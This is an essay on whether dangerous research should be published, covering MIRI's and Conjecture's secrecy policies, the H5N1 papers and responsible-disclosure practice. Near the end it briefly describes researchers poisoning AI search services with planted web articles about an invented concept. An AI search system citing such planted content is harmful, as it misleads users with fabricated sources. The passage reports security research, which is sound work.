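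In February 1946, seven leading figures from the bomb project, including Robert Oppenheimer, signed a statement recommending the release of research withheld during the war (APS News, 2024). Other former project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. Vannevar Bush, who had led the push to build the bomb, had told President Truman in 1945 that the United States couldn't keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. So a secret can in principle be released later, but the people who first kept it may no longer control that decision.

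### MIRI's closed rooms

Grace interviewed Wellerstein for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was studying early attempts to avert predicted dangers. Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit in 2000, and in 2018 its main work was AI alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That November, MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit for safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, no prominent AI research organisation had previously stopped publishing all its findings openly.

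Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, feared that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He explained the problem by comparing two pieces of mathematics, the first of which is interval arithmetic. An ordinary calculator gives a single answer for the square root of 2. Interval arithmetic starts with a range, say 1.9 to 2.1, and returns a range that is sure to contain the answer, about 1.37 to 1.45. The user learns how large the error could be, but the computer doesn't run any faster. If alignment insights were like interval arithmetic, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

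Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though nobody can sort photographs of cats with probability theory alone, and a programmer can build a program that does so without thinking much about the theory. An alignment insight of this kind might also lead to more powerful AI many years later, and Soares thought it very difficult to predict what a given insight would lead to. He concluded that MIRI should delay releases, potentially for a very long time.

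The danger would be smaller if human-level AI were close, because a new insight would have little time to influence how people built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if human-level AI came soon.

The value of a delay depends on what people learn in the meantime. If a result has a 90% chance of being harmless and worth 10 units to the world, and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of damage, publishing it at once is worth 4 units on average. If waiting a year reduces the benefit to 8 units but lets the author find out which kind of result it is, waiting is worth 7.2, because the author will publish only if it is harmless. If the author learns nothing and publishes anyway, the average drops to 2.2. Delay can be the better choice even for a result that looks good on balance, but only if somebody uses the time to investigate.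 Secrecy makes investigation harder, because fewer people can look for the danger.

Soares also claimed that secrecy helped researchers think. He and his colleagues had noticed that they shied away from ideas when they hadn't worked out whether sharing them was safe. At retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, they reported thinking more freely and considering a wider range of ideas. The new policy let them discuss ideas with each other first and decide whether sharing them was safe before telling outsiders. That could save a lot of time at an organisation that reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, its theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. But the evidence for freer thinking was the researchers' own impressions, and outsiders couldn't check whether the researchers had better ideas at the retreats.

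Some of MIRI's reasons for not publishing were sensible but had nothing to do with danger. Explaining early work took time, and Soares thought few people would benefit from it. He compared the work to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's intuitions into equations. If most AI researchers had no use for MIRI's theories, publishing more of them was unlikely to speed up AI soon, though a paper could still have an effect decades later.

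Soares acknowledged that the policy had substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, and would get less feedback from scientists elsewhere. Outsiders working on the same problems would have less to build on, and some might waste time rediscovering what MIRI already knew. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

MIRI allowed exceptions from early on. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who joined after the announcement, arranged with MIRI to keep his work public because he thought alignment needed collaboration across the whole field. One commenter on his decision said that a research programme should be public if everyone involved thought it obviously should be. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) highlighted two public lines of research, on how to describe an agent and on how to reason when none of one's hypotheses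 is true, but warned that MIRI's public work was unrepresentative. The exceptions reduced the policy's drawbacks, but they also suggest that researchers can sometimes tell when an insight is safe to share, which weakens the argument that they can't predict where any insight will lead.

By December 2020, the secret research that Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". It was an attempt to build AI on new foundations that would make it easier to align. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the theory itself. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had told Axios that MIRI's decision would at least generate data about the consequences of secrecy. The decision produced very little such data, because the project might have failed just as badly in public. But if the theory was flawed, outsiders had no chance to point it out.

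Outsiders couldn't judge MIRI's successes either. In 2018 Soares announced that he had solved the original version of a problem about AI systems that design their own successors, and said a paper would come out eventually. One supporter later cited this as a sign of progress under the new policy, but the solution was still unpublished, so the supporter was relying on Soares's word.

### Conjecture's rules

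MIRI had explained why it would keep research secret but gave few details of how. Conjecture laid out a full set of rules in its July 2022 policy, arguing that an organisation needs them because it can't rely on trust alone as it grows. If each person keeps all the company's secrets with probability *q*, and people leak independently, the chance that none of 30 people leaks is *q*^30. The middle column of the table gives Conjecture's figures, and the last column applies the same formula to smaller groups.

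| Chance that each person keeps the secrets | Chance that all 30 do | Largest group with at least a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 10 people |
| 95% | 21% | 2 people |
| 90% | 4% | 1 person |

Conjecture concluded that secrets shared with the whole company would leak. The percentages are only examples, with no stated time period. If each person had a 99% chance of keeping the secrets for one year, the chance that all 30 people would keep them for ten years would be about 5%. Real leaks also aren't independent, since a careless office culture affects everyone.

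The policy's main remedy was to divide the secrets among different people. If 30 people all know the same six secrets, and each person has a 1% chance of leaking everything they know, there is a 26% chance that all six get out. If instead five people know each secret and nobody knows more than one, there is still a 26% chance that something leaks, but it will usually be a single secret. The chance that any particular secret leaks falls to about 5%.

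The policy had three levels of disclosure:

- Secret information could go only to named individuals.
- Private information could go to a looser group, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation.
- Public information could go to anyone, though staff still had to use discretion.

For each new project, the project lead and the "infohazard coordinator", Connor Leahy, discussed what it covered, where the information already existed and who knew about it, and then chose a level. Leahy had access to every secret and private project. Anyone could ask to start a project as a secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing. Any project that could conceivably make AI more powerful was supposed to start as a secret.

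Each secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and which details they could share more widely. To add someone to a secret project, a member consulted the project lead, then gave the other members a chance to object. The coordinator settled disputes and could veto even a unanimous choice. Staff were to share secret and private information by word of mouth where possible. The policy even restricted talk of using known techniques to train AI faster, because that could create an attention hazard.

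A change of level needed more agreement the further the information would spread.

| Change | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every project member and the coordinator agree |
| Private to public | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree |
| Public to private | Staff should avoid this, because it is hard to retract information |
| Public or private to secret | The proposer makes the case to the coordinator, and in most cases the project lead must agree too |

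The policy summed up the reason for this caution as "No take-back-sies". Anyone, including senior leaders, who intentionally leaked a secret would lose their job. Leahy would decide whether a leak was intentional, or his deputy would if Leahy was the suspect.

A single project member could therefore block publication. That is a reasonable safeguard against a catastrophic leak, but one person's mistaken fear could also keep useful work unpublished. Conjecture itself wrote that "99% of ideas are not solutions, they are brain food", and that their whole value comes from sharing them. It also warned that people who don't know about each other's projects may duplicate work.

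Conjecture promised to review the policy every quarter and was still recruiting the trusted outsiders when it published the rules. It is unclear whether the reviews took place or whether any secret project ever became public.

### Leake's call for silence

Tamsin Leake, a writer on AI alignment, went further and urged people to stop publishing ideas about AI altogether. Leake considered almost all such ideas potentially exfohazardous, in Yudkowsky's sense. Far more people, with far more money, are trying to build superintelligent AI than to make it safe, so the people building it will probably get more out of any published insight. Leake therefore thought researchers should ask whether a paper helps alignment more than it helps everyone else, not just whether it helps alignment a little.

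Leake rejected the usual excuses for publishing. An idea that is already public can still become better known, so nobody should help spread it further, even if the ship has "85% sailed". A contribution to the wrong side still counts when it is small. Labelling an idea as dangerous doesn't help much, because readers learn from the label that the idea is powerful.

The argument's weak point is that withholding ideas would make alignment research harder. Leake accepted this but thought the current habit of publishing was worse. Leake wanted trusted researchers to share ideas privately, but admitted that no system for this existed and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves.

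Whether Leake is right depends on whether withholding research delays superintelligence more than it delays alignment. For example, if alignment researchers who publish need 15 years, and their papers help others build superintelligence in 12, alignment arrives three years too late. If withholding delays superintelligence to 14 years, that gap grows to six years if alignment then takes 20, but shrinks to two if it takes 16. Nobody has measured these delays, so Leake's conclusion rests on a guess about their size.

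A private network would reduce the delay to alignment, and Conjecture's "private" level was partly an attempt to create one. But Conjecture's own calculation implies a limit on the size of such a network. Even if each member were 99% reliable, a network of 100 people would have only a 37% chance of keeping its secrets.

### MIRI goes public

In 2023 MIRI made public communication and policy its main priorities, ahead of research. Its leaders had become more doubtful that alignment research would succeed in time. The public and politicians had also received MIRI's warnings, including an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*, better than its leaders expected. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and it considered candour a good default when making that case.

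This was only a partial reversal. A warning that AI could kill everyone is much less useful to an engineer than a new algorithm, and MIRI could issue the warning while keeping the algorithm secret. But publicity about how powerful AI may become could attract people who want to build it, which is the kind of risk Leake worried about.

The secrecy still makes it hard for donors to judge MIRI. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), one reader asked for a list of its recent work and budgets. If some projects were too dangerous to describe, the reader wanted a cost breakdown for the others and whatever MIRI could say about the dangerous ones, such as the hours spent. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, replied that MIRI had adopted "closed-by-default research" years earlier to avoid speeding up AI, but that people overestimated how much it had withheld for that reason. He said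 MIRI didn't publish complete lists mainly because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one.

When the reader asked which projects had succeeded, he named two public ones, MIRI's earlier theoretical research on agents and its 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He said a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced "(essentially) nothing", though he still thought it had been the right bet. He valued the theoretical research partly because many of its ideas had become foundational in other people's discussions of agency, which couldn't have happened if MIRI had kept them secret.

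## The case for publishing by default

Supporters of publishing by default think most research gains from being shared, as MIRI's theory of agency did, so they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a result secret. Their case rests on five claims:

- Authors miss errors that only open scrutiny will find.
- The people who could build defences are numerous, and nobody can name them all in advance.
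- Capable adversaries often know the information already.
- Attempts to suppress information draw attention to it.
- Secrecy tends to grow once people allow it.

Secrecy can prevent outsiders from finding errors or building defences. It achieves less if adversaries already know the information or notice that someone is hiding it. And if secrecy tends to spread to other work, it may be worth publishing even a result that would be slightly safer unpublished.

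### Shared findings and open designs

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described the norms he thought held science together. One of them, which he called "communism", was the common ownership of findings. A discoverer earns recognition but has no right to keep the discovery, so secrecy breaks the norm. Merton thought Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left much of his work unpublished, had been too modest for the good of science. Robert Oppenheimer, of the atomic bomb project, said that secrecy "strikes at the very root of what science is" (quoted in Satyanarayana, 2011, *Dual dual-use research of concern*).

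Merton's norm helps explain why physicists found secrecy so painful in 1939. If scientists are rewarded mainly with recognition, they get nothing for an unpublished result, which is why Joliot worried about credit and Szilard wanted to pay young physicists extra. But the norm only describes what scientists expect of each other, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular result is safe to share.

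Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, had made a more practical argument in an 1883 essay on military codes. He held that a cipher system should stay safe even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. Only the key, a short piece of information like a password, needs to be secret. Many people have to know the system, so it will probably leak, and an army can change a key much faster than it can retrain everyone in a new system. Modern cryptographers add that outsiders can test a published design. Users have some reason to trust a design that hundreds of experts have tried and failed to break, whereas a secret design may have been tested only by its inventor.

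### Full disclosure

Locksmiths argued about whether to publish security flaws long before programmers did. In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs picked two famous English locks, and some people doubted whether anyone should discuss the locks' flaws openly. His defenders replied that burglars already knew more about picking locks than a book could teach them, so secrecy mainly kept the owners ignorant.

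The "full disclosure" movement in computer security revived this argument in the 1990s. Researchers complained that software companies often ignored private reports of flaws. Researchers could instead post the details of a flaw publicly on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. Customers could then protect themselves, for instance by turning off the faulty program, and the company had to fix the flaw or lose customers' trust.

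Full disclosure also helps attackers, because they read mailing lists too and some learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Many researchers therefore moved to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the company first and publish once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. But the threat of publication, the most lasting part of full disclosure, still makes reluctant companies act.

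### NSDD-189

During the Cold War, American officials feared that the Soviet bloc was taking military technology from American laboratories. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson concluded that a significant amount of technology had leaked, but that universities and open publication had contributed little. On 21 September 1985, the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Reagan's spokesman said in *Statement by Principal Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Policy for Release* (1985) that many people feared efforts to stop leaks would also restrain the free exchange of basic science.

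The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It says the products of this research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, an agency has to classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. Officials can't let a university do open research and then place informal limits on the paper. This makes it harder to expand secrecy, because someone with the authority to classify has to take responsibility for each restriction.

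Besides classification, the directive allows such research to be restricted under other US statutes, such as those on export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and the memorandum sent with it contained a loophole. The Defense Department nevertheless reaffirmed the policy in a later memorandum. Universities welcomed the memorandum, and the Association of American Universities posted it as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

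American policymakers are again asking how open research should be. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* describes the issue for Congress as whether the risks of openness may outweigh its benefits. In August 2026 the White House published a science strategy calling for "novel security solutions" to protect American research, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026).

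These arguments for openness came mostly from disputes over ordinary secrets. Kerckhoffs was thinking of an enemy army, software companies wanted to avoid embarrassment, and Reagan's officials were worried about the Soviet Union. It was harder to argue for openness about a virus that could infect people on every side.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. By early 2012 about 60% of those with known infections had died, but the virus hardly ever spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread more easily. Each made a version that passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work.

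Fouchier told an influenza conference that his result was "very bad news" and called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee with only advisory power, to review both papers before publication.

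| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2011 | The teams submit their papers to *Science* and *Nature* |
| 20 December 2011 | NIH announces the board's advice to publish the conclusions without the details |
| 20 January 2012 | Flu researchers announce a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind |
| 31 January 2012 | Board members explain their advice in *Science* and say it was unanimous |
| 16–17 February 2012 | A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting concludes that redaction won't work for these papers |
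| 29–30 March 2012 | The board backs full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously, and votes 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision |
| 20 April 2012 | The NIH director announces that he and the US health secretary agree |
| May and June 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper, then *Science* publishes Fouchier's |

The official statements from these months appear in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), and NIH gave the submission date in a press statement on the NSABB meeting (2012).

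The board first advised publishing the general finding without the detailed data and methods. Its members wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, so that governments could prepare. But they thought the methods might help somebody make such a virus, and they judged the potential harm "of unusually high magnitude". They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position to that of physicists in the 1940s.

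Both teams reluctantly agreed to leave out the details, according to a news report quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2011). The government promised to set up secure access for researchers with a legitimate need to see them. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, made that a condition of withholding anything, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Asks Science Journals to Redact Flu Research* (2012). Fouchier seriously doubted that the government could limit access to a controlled list of people.

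In January Fouchier and Kawaoka argued publicly for release. According to Science Chronicle (2016), Fouchier wrote that his team had used only methods and information already in the scientific literature, and Kawaoka wrote that the field needed new ideas from researchers in other areas. Wendy Barclay, a flu virologist at Imperial College London, asked in Scoop's *Bioweapons* who would "qualify" to see restricted data and how anyone would decide.

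Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, thought redaction defeated the purpose of a scientific paper, which is to let others repeat the work. He also said in National Geographic's *Should the new flu stay secret?* that the board's advice had no scientific basis, because nobody could conclude from Fouchier's experiment that the changes would affect transmission between people. That argument both supports and weakens the case for publication, because if the ferret results are a poor guide to transmission between people, they are less useful to an attacker and also to anyone watching for a human pandemic.

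Twenty-two people attended the WHO meeting, including some directly involved in the research. They read the full and redacted versions and found two practical problems with redaction. Because the methods weren't new, a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. And nobody had a way to send the details to health laboratories around the world while keeping them confidential. The participants preferred full publication, but wanted a public explanation of the research and a review of its safety first. They rejected redaction only for these two papers, and thought a system of restricted access might be needed in future.

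### Why the board changed its mind

By the end of March the board had different evidence to consider. The authors had revised their papers and answered questions in person. The members had also seen unpublished data on the virus in the wild and received a classified security briefing.

In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers did not appear to allow misuse in the near term, because the viruses they described did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority also thought the data could help health officials monitor the virus and choose vaccine strains, and feared that other countries would be less willing to cooperate if the United States withheld useful health information.

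The minority, by contrast, thought Fouchier's virus appeared to combine airborne spread with the lethality of the original strain, and that his data would be "immediately and directly enabling" to someone who wanted to misuse them. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance couldn't detect such a virus in real time before it spread. Publication might even lead health officials to look for the laboratory mutations when different ones mattered more in nature.

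So the members who split 12 to 6 disagreed about what one manuscript showed, not just about how to weigh openness against safety. Fouchier's early description had also made the virus sound worse than later reports did. According to a *New York Times* passage reproduced by emptywheel, ferrets that caught the virus through the air had survived.

Kawaoka believed that a better understanding of the public health implications had influenced the board, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* puts more weight on the lack of alternatives. It argues that NSDD-189 left only open publication or classification, and that classifying the papers was unworkable because the teams had done the research in an unclassified setting. The paper is right about what the government could impose, but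 authors and editors could still have chosen to leave details out, as they had agreed to do in December. They lacked a working system for sharing the omitted details.

### What each side took from the dispute

Supporters of openness take the case as evidence that redaction can seem reasonable but prove hard to carry out. They can also point to other disputes in which publication won. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that editors and review boards ultimately chose to publish the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, work on H7N1 flu and the synthesis of horsepox. But these decisions don't show that publishing was right. A few years without attacks would also be weak evidence, because the danger is a rare event that might come decades later.

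Critics concluded that the review came too late. The board had said that researchers should identify such problems well before a manuscript is ready for publication. Ehrlich, who had signed the board's January article, complained in *H5N1* (2014) that there was still no consensus on how to oversee dual-use research.

The US government responded mainly by changing how it chose which research to fund. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a 2013 framework that set seven mandatory conditions for funding certain H5N1 experiments. One was that the virus could arise naturally, and another was that the researchers expected to share their results broadly. Under the second of these, the government shouldn't fund an experiment whose results would be too dangerous to share.

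That approach keeps publication as the default and makes it less likely that an author will finish a paper nobody will publish. But it depends on predicting the results, and it doesn't cover every researcher. The American policies that Epstein reviews, up to 2024, applied only to government-funded research. The policy that replaced them in 2026 also has officials assess dangerous research before they award public money, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

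### Testing the five claims

The H5N1 dispute supports the claim that scrutiny finds errors, because the board changed its assessment after questioning the authors and other experts. But the meeting was closed, so this scrutiny required competent, independent critics but not publication. Publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, was in publicly readable code for about two years before researchers found it in 2014. The best reply in favor of publishing is that a closed group has to choose its critics in advance and may choose people who share its mistakes.

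The number of potential defenders matters for the same reason as the number of potential attackers. Suppose each reader has a one-in-10,000 chance of seeing how to build a defence. The chance that at least one reader sees it is only 0.2% among 20 readers, but 99.3% among 50,000. If the 20 readers are specialists with a one-in-20 chance each, their combined chance rises to 64%. Restricting access therefore loses little when experts are easy to identify, but it loses a great deal when the useful idea might come from another field, as Kawaoka argued. Once someone has the idea, somebody must still build the defence and get it to the people who need it.

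The claim that adversaries already know is most plausible for governments and other well-equipped groups. Even they may know a general idea, such as the reactor, without knowing a detail that makes it work, such as the carbon figure. The claim is weakest for people who might want mass destruction but lack the skill to discover a method themselves, the group that most worried Bostrom and van der Merwe. Fouchier answered that recreating his virus would take a large, highly skilled team and specialised facilities. That was a good reply in 2011, but a published method stays available as equipment improves and more people learn to use it.

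Suppression can draw attention, as it did when Flerov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from the journals. The request to redact the H5N1 papers also made headlines around the world, although Fouchier's own announcement had already attracted reporters. This is more a reason to avoid public battles over secrecy than to publish everything, because a researcher who quietly drops a project leaves no gap for anyone to notice.

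The strongest evidence that secrecy grows is the wartime restrictions on nuclear research that became permanent. The H5N1 restrictions lasted only a few months. The board had no power to enforce its advice, journals and foreign governments could object, and the researchers wanted to publish. Secrecy is more likely to last when the people who impose it can also stop others from challenging it.

### Harms that nobody can patch

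Kerckhoffs's principle and full disclosure both depend on someone being able to repair the damage. An army can change its key and a company can release a corrected program, but nobody can do the same for the human immune system.

The case for openness is weakest when publishing can't speed up a fix. Suppose a biologist finds an easy way to make a new and deadly virus with ordinary equipment. She tells the health authorities, who reply that they have no vaccine and can't control the equipment. A software researcher who reports a flaw might put pressure on the company by setting a 90-day deadline for publication. A deadline would be pointless here, because the authorities already want a solution and don't have one. Publishing on day 91 would expose everybody to the danger without making a vaccine arrive sooner.

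Its defenders have two main replies. One is that the threat may arise naturally anyway. When the NIH director approved the H5N1 papers, he argued that they would help officials detect and defend against a virus that might evolve in the wild. This reply doesn't apply to a pathogen that is very unlikely to arise without human help. Epstein considers the 2013 condition about natural evolution the most important of the seven for that reason, and criticises the 2024 policy for leaving it out.

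The other reply is that governments should control dangerous materials and laboratories instead of information. Such controls work well for nuclear weapons, whose ingredients are scarce, but would offer little protection against Yudkowsky's household weapon.

### What defenders of openness would withhold

Few defenders of openness would publish everything. Kerckhoffs wanted the key kept secret, and NSDD-189 allows the government to classify research when national security requires it. The biosecurity board favours unrestricted publication unless information could be directly misused to create a significant near-term risk to public health, or the risk is so great that no benefit could justify it. Even the members who voted to release Fouchier's paper said it should not include anything that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and airborne. They expected that "in the very near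 future" there would be results that should go only to selected researchers, and urged the government to create a secure way of sharing them.

Scientists still disagree about which information is too dangerous to publish. In *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson criticised his colleagues for agonising over which information is dangerous and never deciding. He was responding to a discussion in which Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, had said it was hard to separate dangerous information from harmless information that ought to circulate. Wain-Hobson is right that endless debate can become an excuse, but the question is harder than his title suggests, because 18 board members had read the same H5N1 manuscript and disagreed about whether it was too dangerous to publish.

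Wain-Hobson would rather stop the most dangerous experiments than argue about the papers afterwards. That August, W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that the United States needs gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new or stronger properties, to fight future pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson challenged them to name one case in which making a pathogen more dangerous had helped anyone develop a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. If there are no such cases, publication has much less benefit to weigh against the risk.

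Others want the research to continue but reject the assumption that all of it must be public. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* rejects "blanket restrictions" but recommends that journals and institutions review dangerous papers before submission. Authors could then redact or delay particular details when the foreseeable harm outweighs the benefit of immediate release, and genuine researchers could still access them.

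## The case for weighing each result and releasing in stages

In 2012 the H5N1 authors had to choose between making their methods public and showing them to almost nobody, because no system existed for sharing them with selected researchers. Many writers on dangerous research think authors should be able to leave out a detail, delay publication, share the sensitive part with vetted people, or publish in full. They think authors should choose after examining the particular result, without a presumption for or against publishing.

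*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues against treating the decision as a trade-off between openness and secrecy, because either can backfire. It recommends disclosing information in the way that most favors people with good intentions over people who want to do harm. That can mean telling the public and specialists different things. For example, *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024) considers it safe to say that some companies selling made-to-order DNA don't screen their orders properly, but not to circulate a list of those companies. A legislator who wants to require screening needs only the general fact, and the list would mostly help someone looking for a careless supplier.

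### Ways to publish less than everything

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, has listed the main options for timing a release. It wrote the list for machine learning, but most of the options would work in any field.

| Option | When the authors publish |
|---|---|
| Delayed release | When they are satisfied that defences are in place |
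| Staged release | In steps, with less powerful versions first, while they watch what people do with them |
| Timed release | On a date they announce in advance |
| Evented release | When something specific happens, such as another group coming close to the same result |
| Periodic evaluation | They announce a date on which they will reconsider |

A timed release commits the authors to openness, but a delayed release could last for ever if nobody builds the defences.

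Authors can also release parts of their work separately, such as the insight, data, trained model and training code from a machine learning project. They can let people use a program over the internet without giving them a copy, which also lets the authors limit how much anyone uses it. They can also choose whom to tell. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that telling one key researcher about an idea sometimes achieves nearly all the benefit of sharing it and avoids most of the risk.

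An author who waits to publish may lose credit for a discovery, which worried Joliot in 1939. Partnership on AI suggests one remedy, a cryptographic hash, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single word of the document changes the string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the words. An author could post the hash today and the paper in three years, and anyone could then check that the paper already existed on the earlier date.

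These methods make misuse harder and give other people time to prepare, but none of them will keep a secret permanently. Their value therefore depends on whether anyone can use that time.

### What to ask about a result

Lewis and colleagues' first test is whether the information would make harm much easier to cause than widely available information already does. This depends on counterfactual availability, meaning how soon and how easily others would get the information if the author didn't publish it. Availability varies with the likely attackers, since sophisticated states probably already know an easily discovered fact that many unskilled people would never find.

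Bakerlee and Alexanian, who wrote their guidance for discussions among people new to biosecurity, estimate how much risk early publication could add. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years and that will become widely known in ten years anyway. Publicising it now would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, which is 50% longer. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. But the 5% was a share of the total risk, so the total would rise by 2.5%, not 2.5 percentage points. If the chance of a catastrophe was 10%, it would become 10.25%. An extra 0.25 percentage points is still a terrible amount of risk for one careless blog post to add, but it is a tenth of the increase they give.

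Another test is how many of the other steps an attacker needs are still unpublished. Suppose a harmful project needs four unpublished steps, and an attacker has a 10% chance of working out each. Publishing one step raises the attacker's chance of completing all four from 0.01% to 0.1%. If the other three steps are already public, publishing the last one raises the chance from 10% to 100%. Lewis and colleagues add that the hardest part matters most, and that it may be a practical skill or a general technique instead of an experimental result. Information is also more dangerous if it can replace something the attacker lacks, such as money or equipment, and its danger can grow as technology gets cheaper.

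Lewis and colleagues say that authors should usually treat uncertainty about the hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a catastrophic risk is worse than overestimating it. But they also think finding out how large the hazard is would be very valuable, and excessive secrecy can prevent that.

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins didn't seem to neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they kept its genetic sequence out of the public databases until there was a treatment, which also limited how many laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The researchers' caution had prolonged concern about a toxin that was already treatable. Giving samples to a few expert laboratories straight away might have revealed the mistake sooner without making the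 sequence public.

Lewis and colleagues think a case from 2001 called for more caution. Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations had altered the mousepox virus, and the new version killed vaccinated mice. Some people feared that others could do the same to smallpox, a related virus. Botulinum toxin would be hard to spread widely enough to cause a global catastrophe, but a smallpox virus that resisted vaccines could threaten civilisation. The Australian government favoured publication partly because another team might otherwise create something similar by accident. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs. Lewis and colleagues say that such a severe worst case demands stronger reasons for publishing, but they don't say whether publishing was right.

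### Asking before the paper is finished

An author who has finished a hazardous paper has few good options, since a public argument over suppressing it may draw attention to the danger. Lewis and colleagues therefore want researchers to look for hazards before they start the work. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) divides that job among three groups.

| Who acts | What the Partnership recommends |
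|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report more in each paper, including its possible consequences and the computing power it took; make it normal to discuss consequences |
| Heads of research groups | Review possible harms early in each project; praise people who point them out |
| Conferences and journals | Have peer reviewers check that authors have thought about consequences; set up a separate review for papers that may be too risky to publish |

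The figure for computing power indicates how many other people could afford to repeat the work. Under the last recommendation, ordinary peer reviewers would judge only whether the authors had thought seriously about harm, and other people would decide whether to delay or withhold the paper. The Partnership wants the effort to match the size of the advance, so an author making a small improvement might write a sentence and cite somebody else's longer discussion.

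One question it suggests is what could happen within a year to make authors regret publishing, or regret not publishing. I think authors seldom consider both.

### Telling the maker first

Software researchers have used staged release for decades, in the form of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It usually goes like this:

1. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company or group that maintains the product, with enough detail to reproduce it. If many companies are involved, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them.
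2. The finder sets a deadline. The CERT center normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, allows 90.
3. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix.
4. The maker releases the fix and tells customers to install it.
5. The finder publishes the details. Project Zero usually waits another 30 days after the fix, so that people have time to install it.

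If the maker misses the deadline, the finder can publish anyway. Project Zero cuts the deadline to seven days when attackers are already using the flaw, and can add two weeks when a fix is nearly ready. Hardware flaws can take much longer to fix. In June 2017 Google researchers told chip makers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected most modern processors, and the companies planned to announce them the following January. They had to do so six days early because outsiders had noticed unexplained changes to the Linux operating system and, like Flerov, started guessing at what was being kept secret.

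The procedure works best when somebody is clearly responsible for the product and able to repair it. Partnership on AI doubts that it suits much AI research. If someone finds a way to make realistic fake videos, the weakness is in human eyesight, which no company can patch. The finder could tell people who build detectors for fake videos, but would have to identify them without announcing the discovery.

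Flaws in a particular AI product are easier to report. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept and posted articles about it on ordinary websites. Within a week, eight of the ten AI search services they tested were citing the articles. The researchers could report the problem to the affected parties, much as they would a software bug.

### GPT-2

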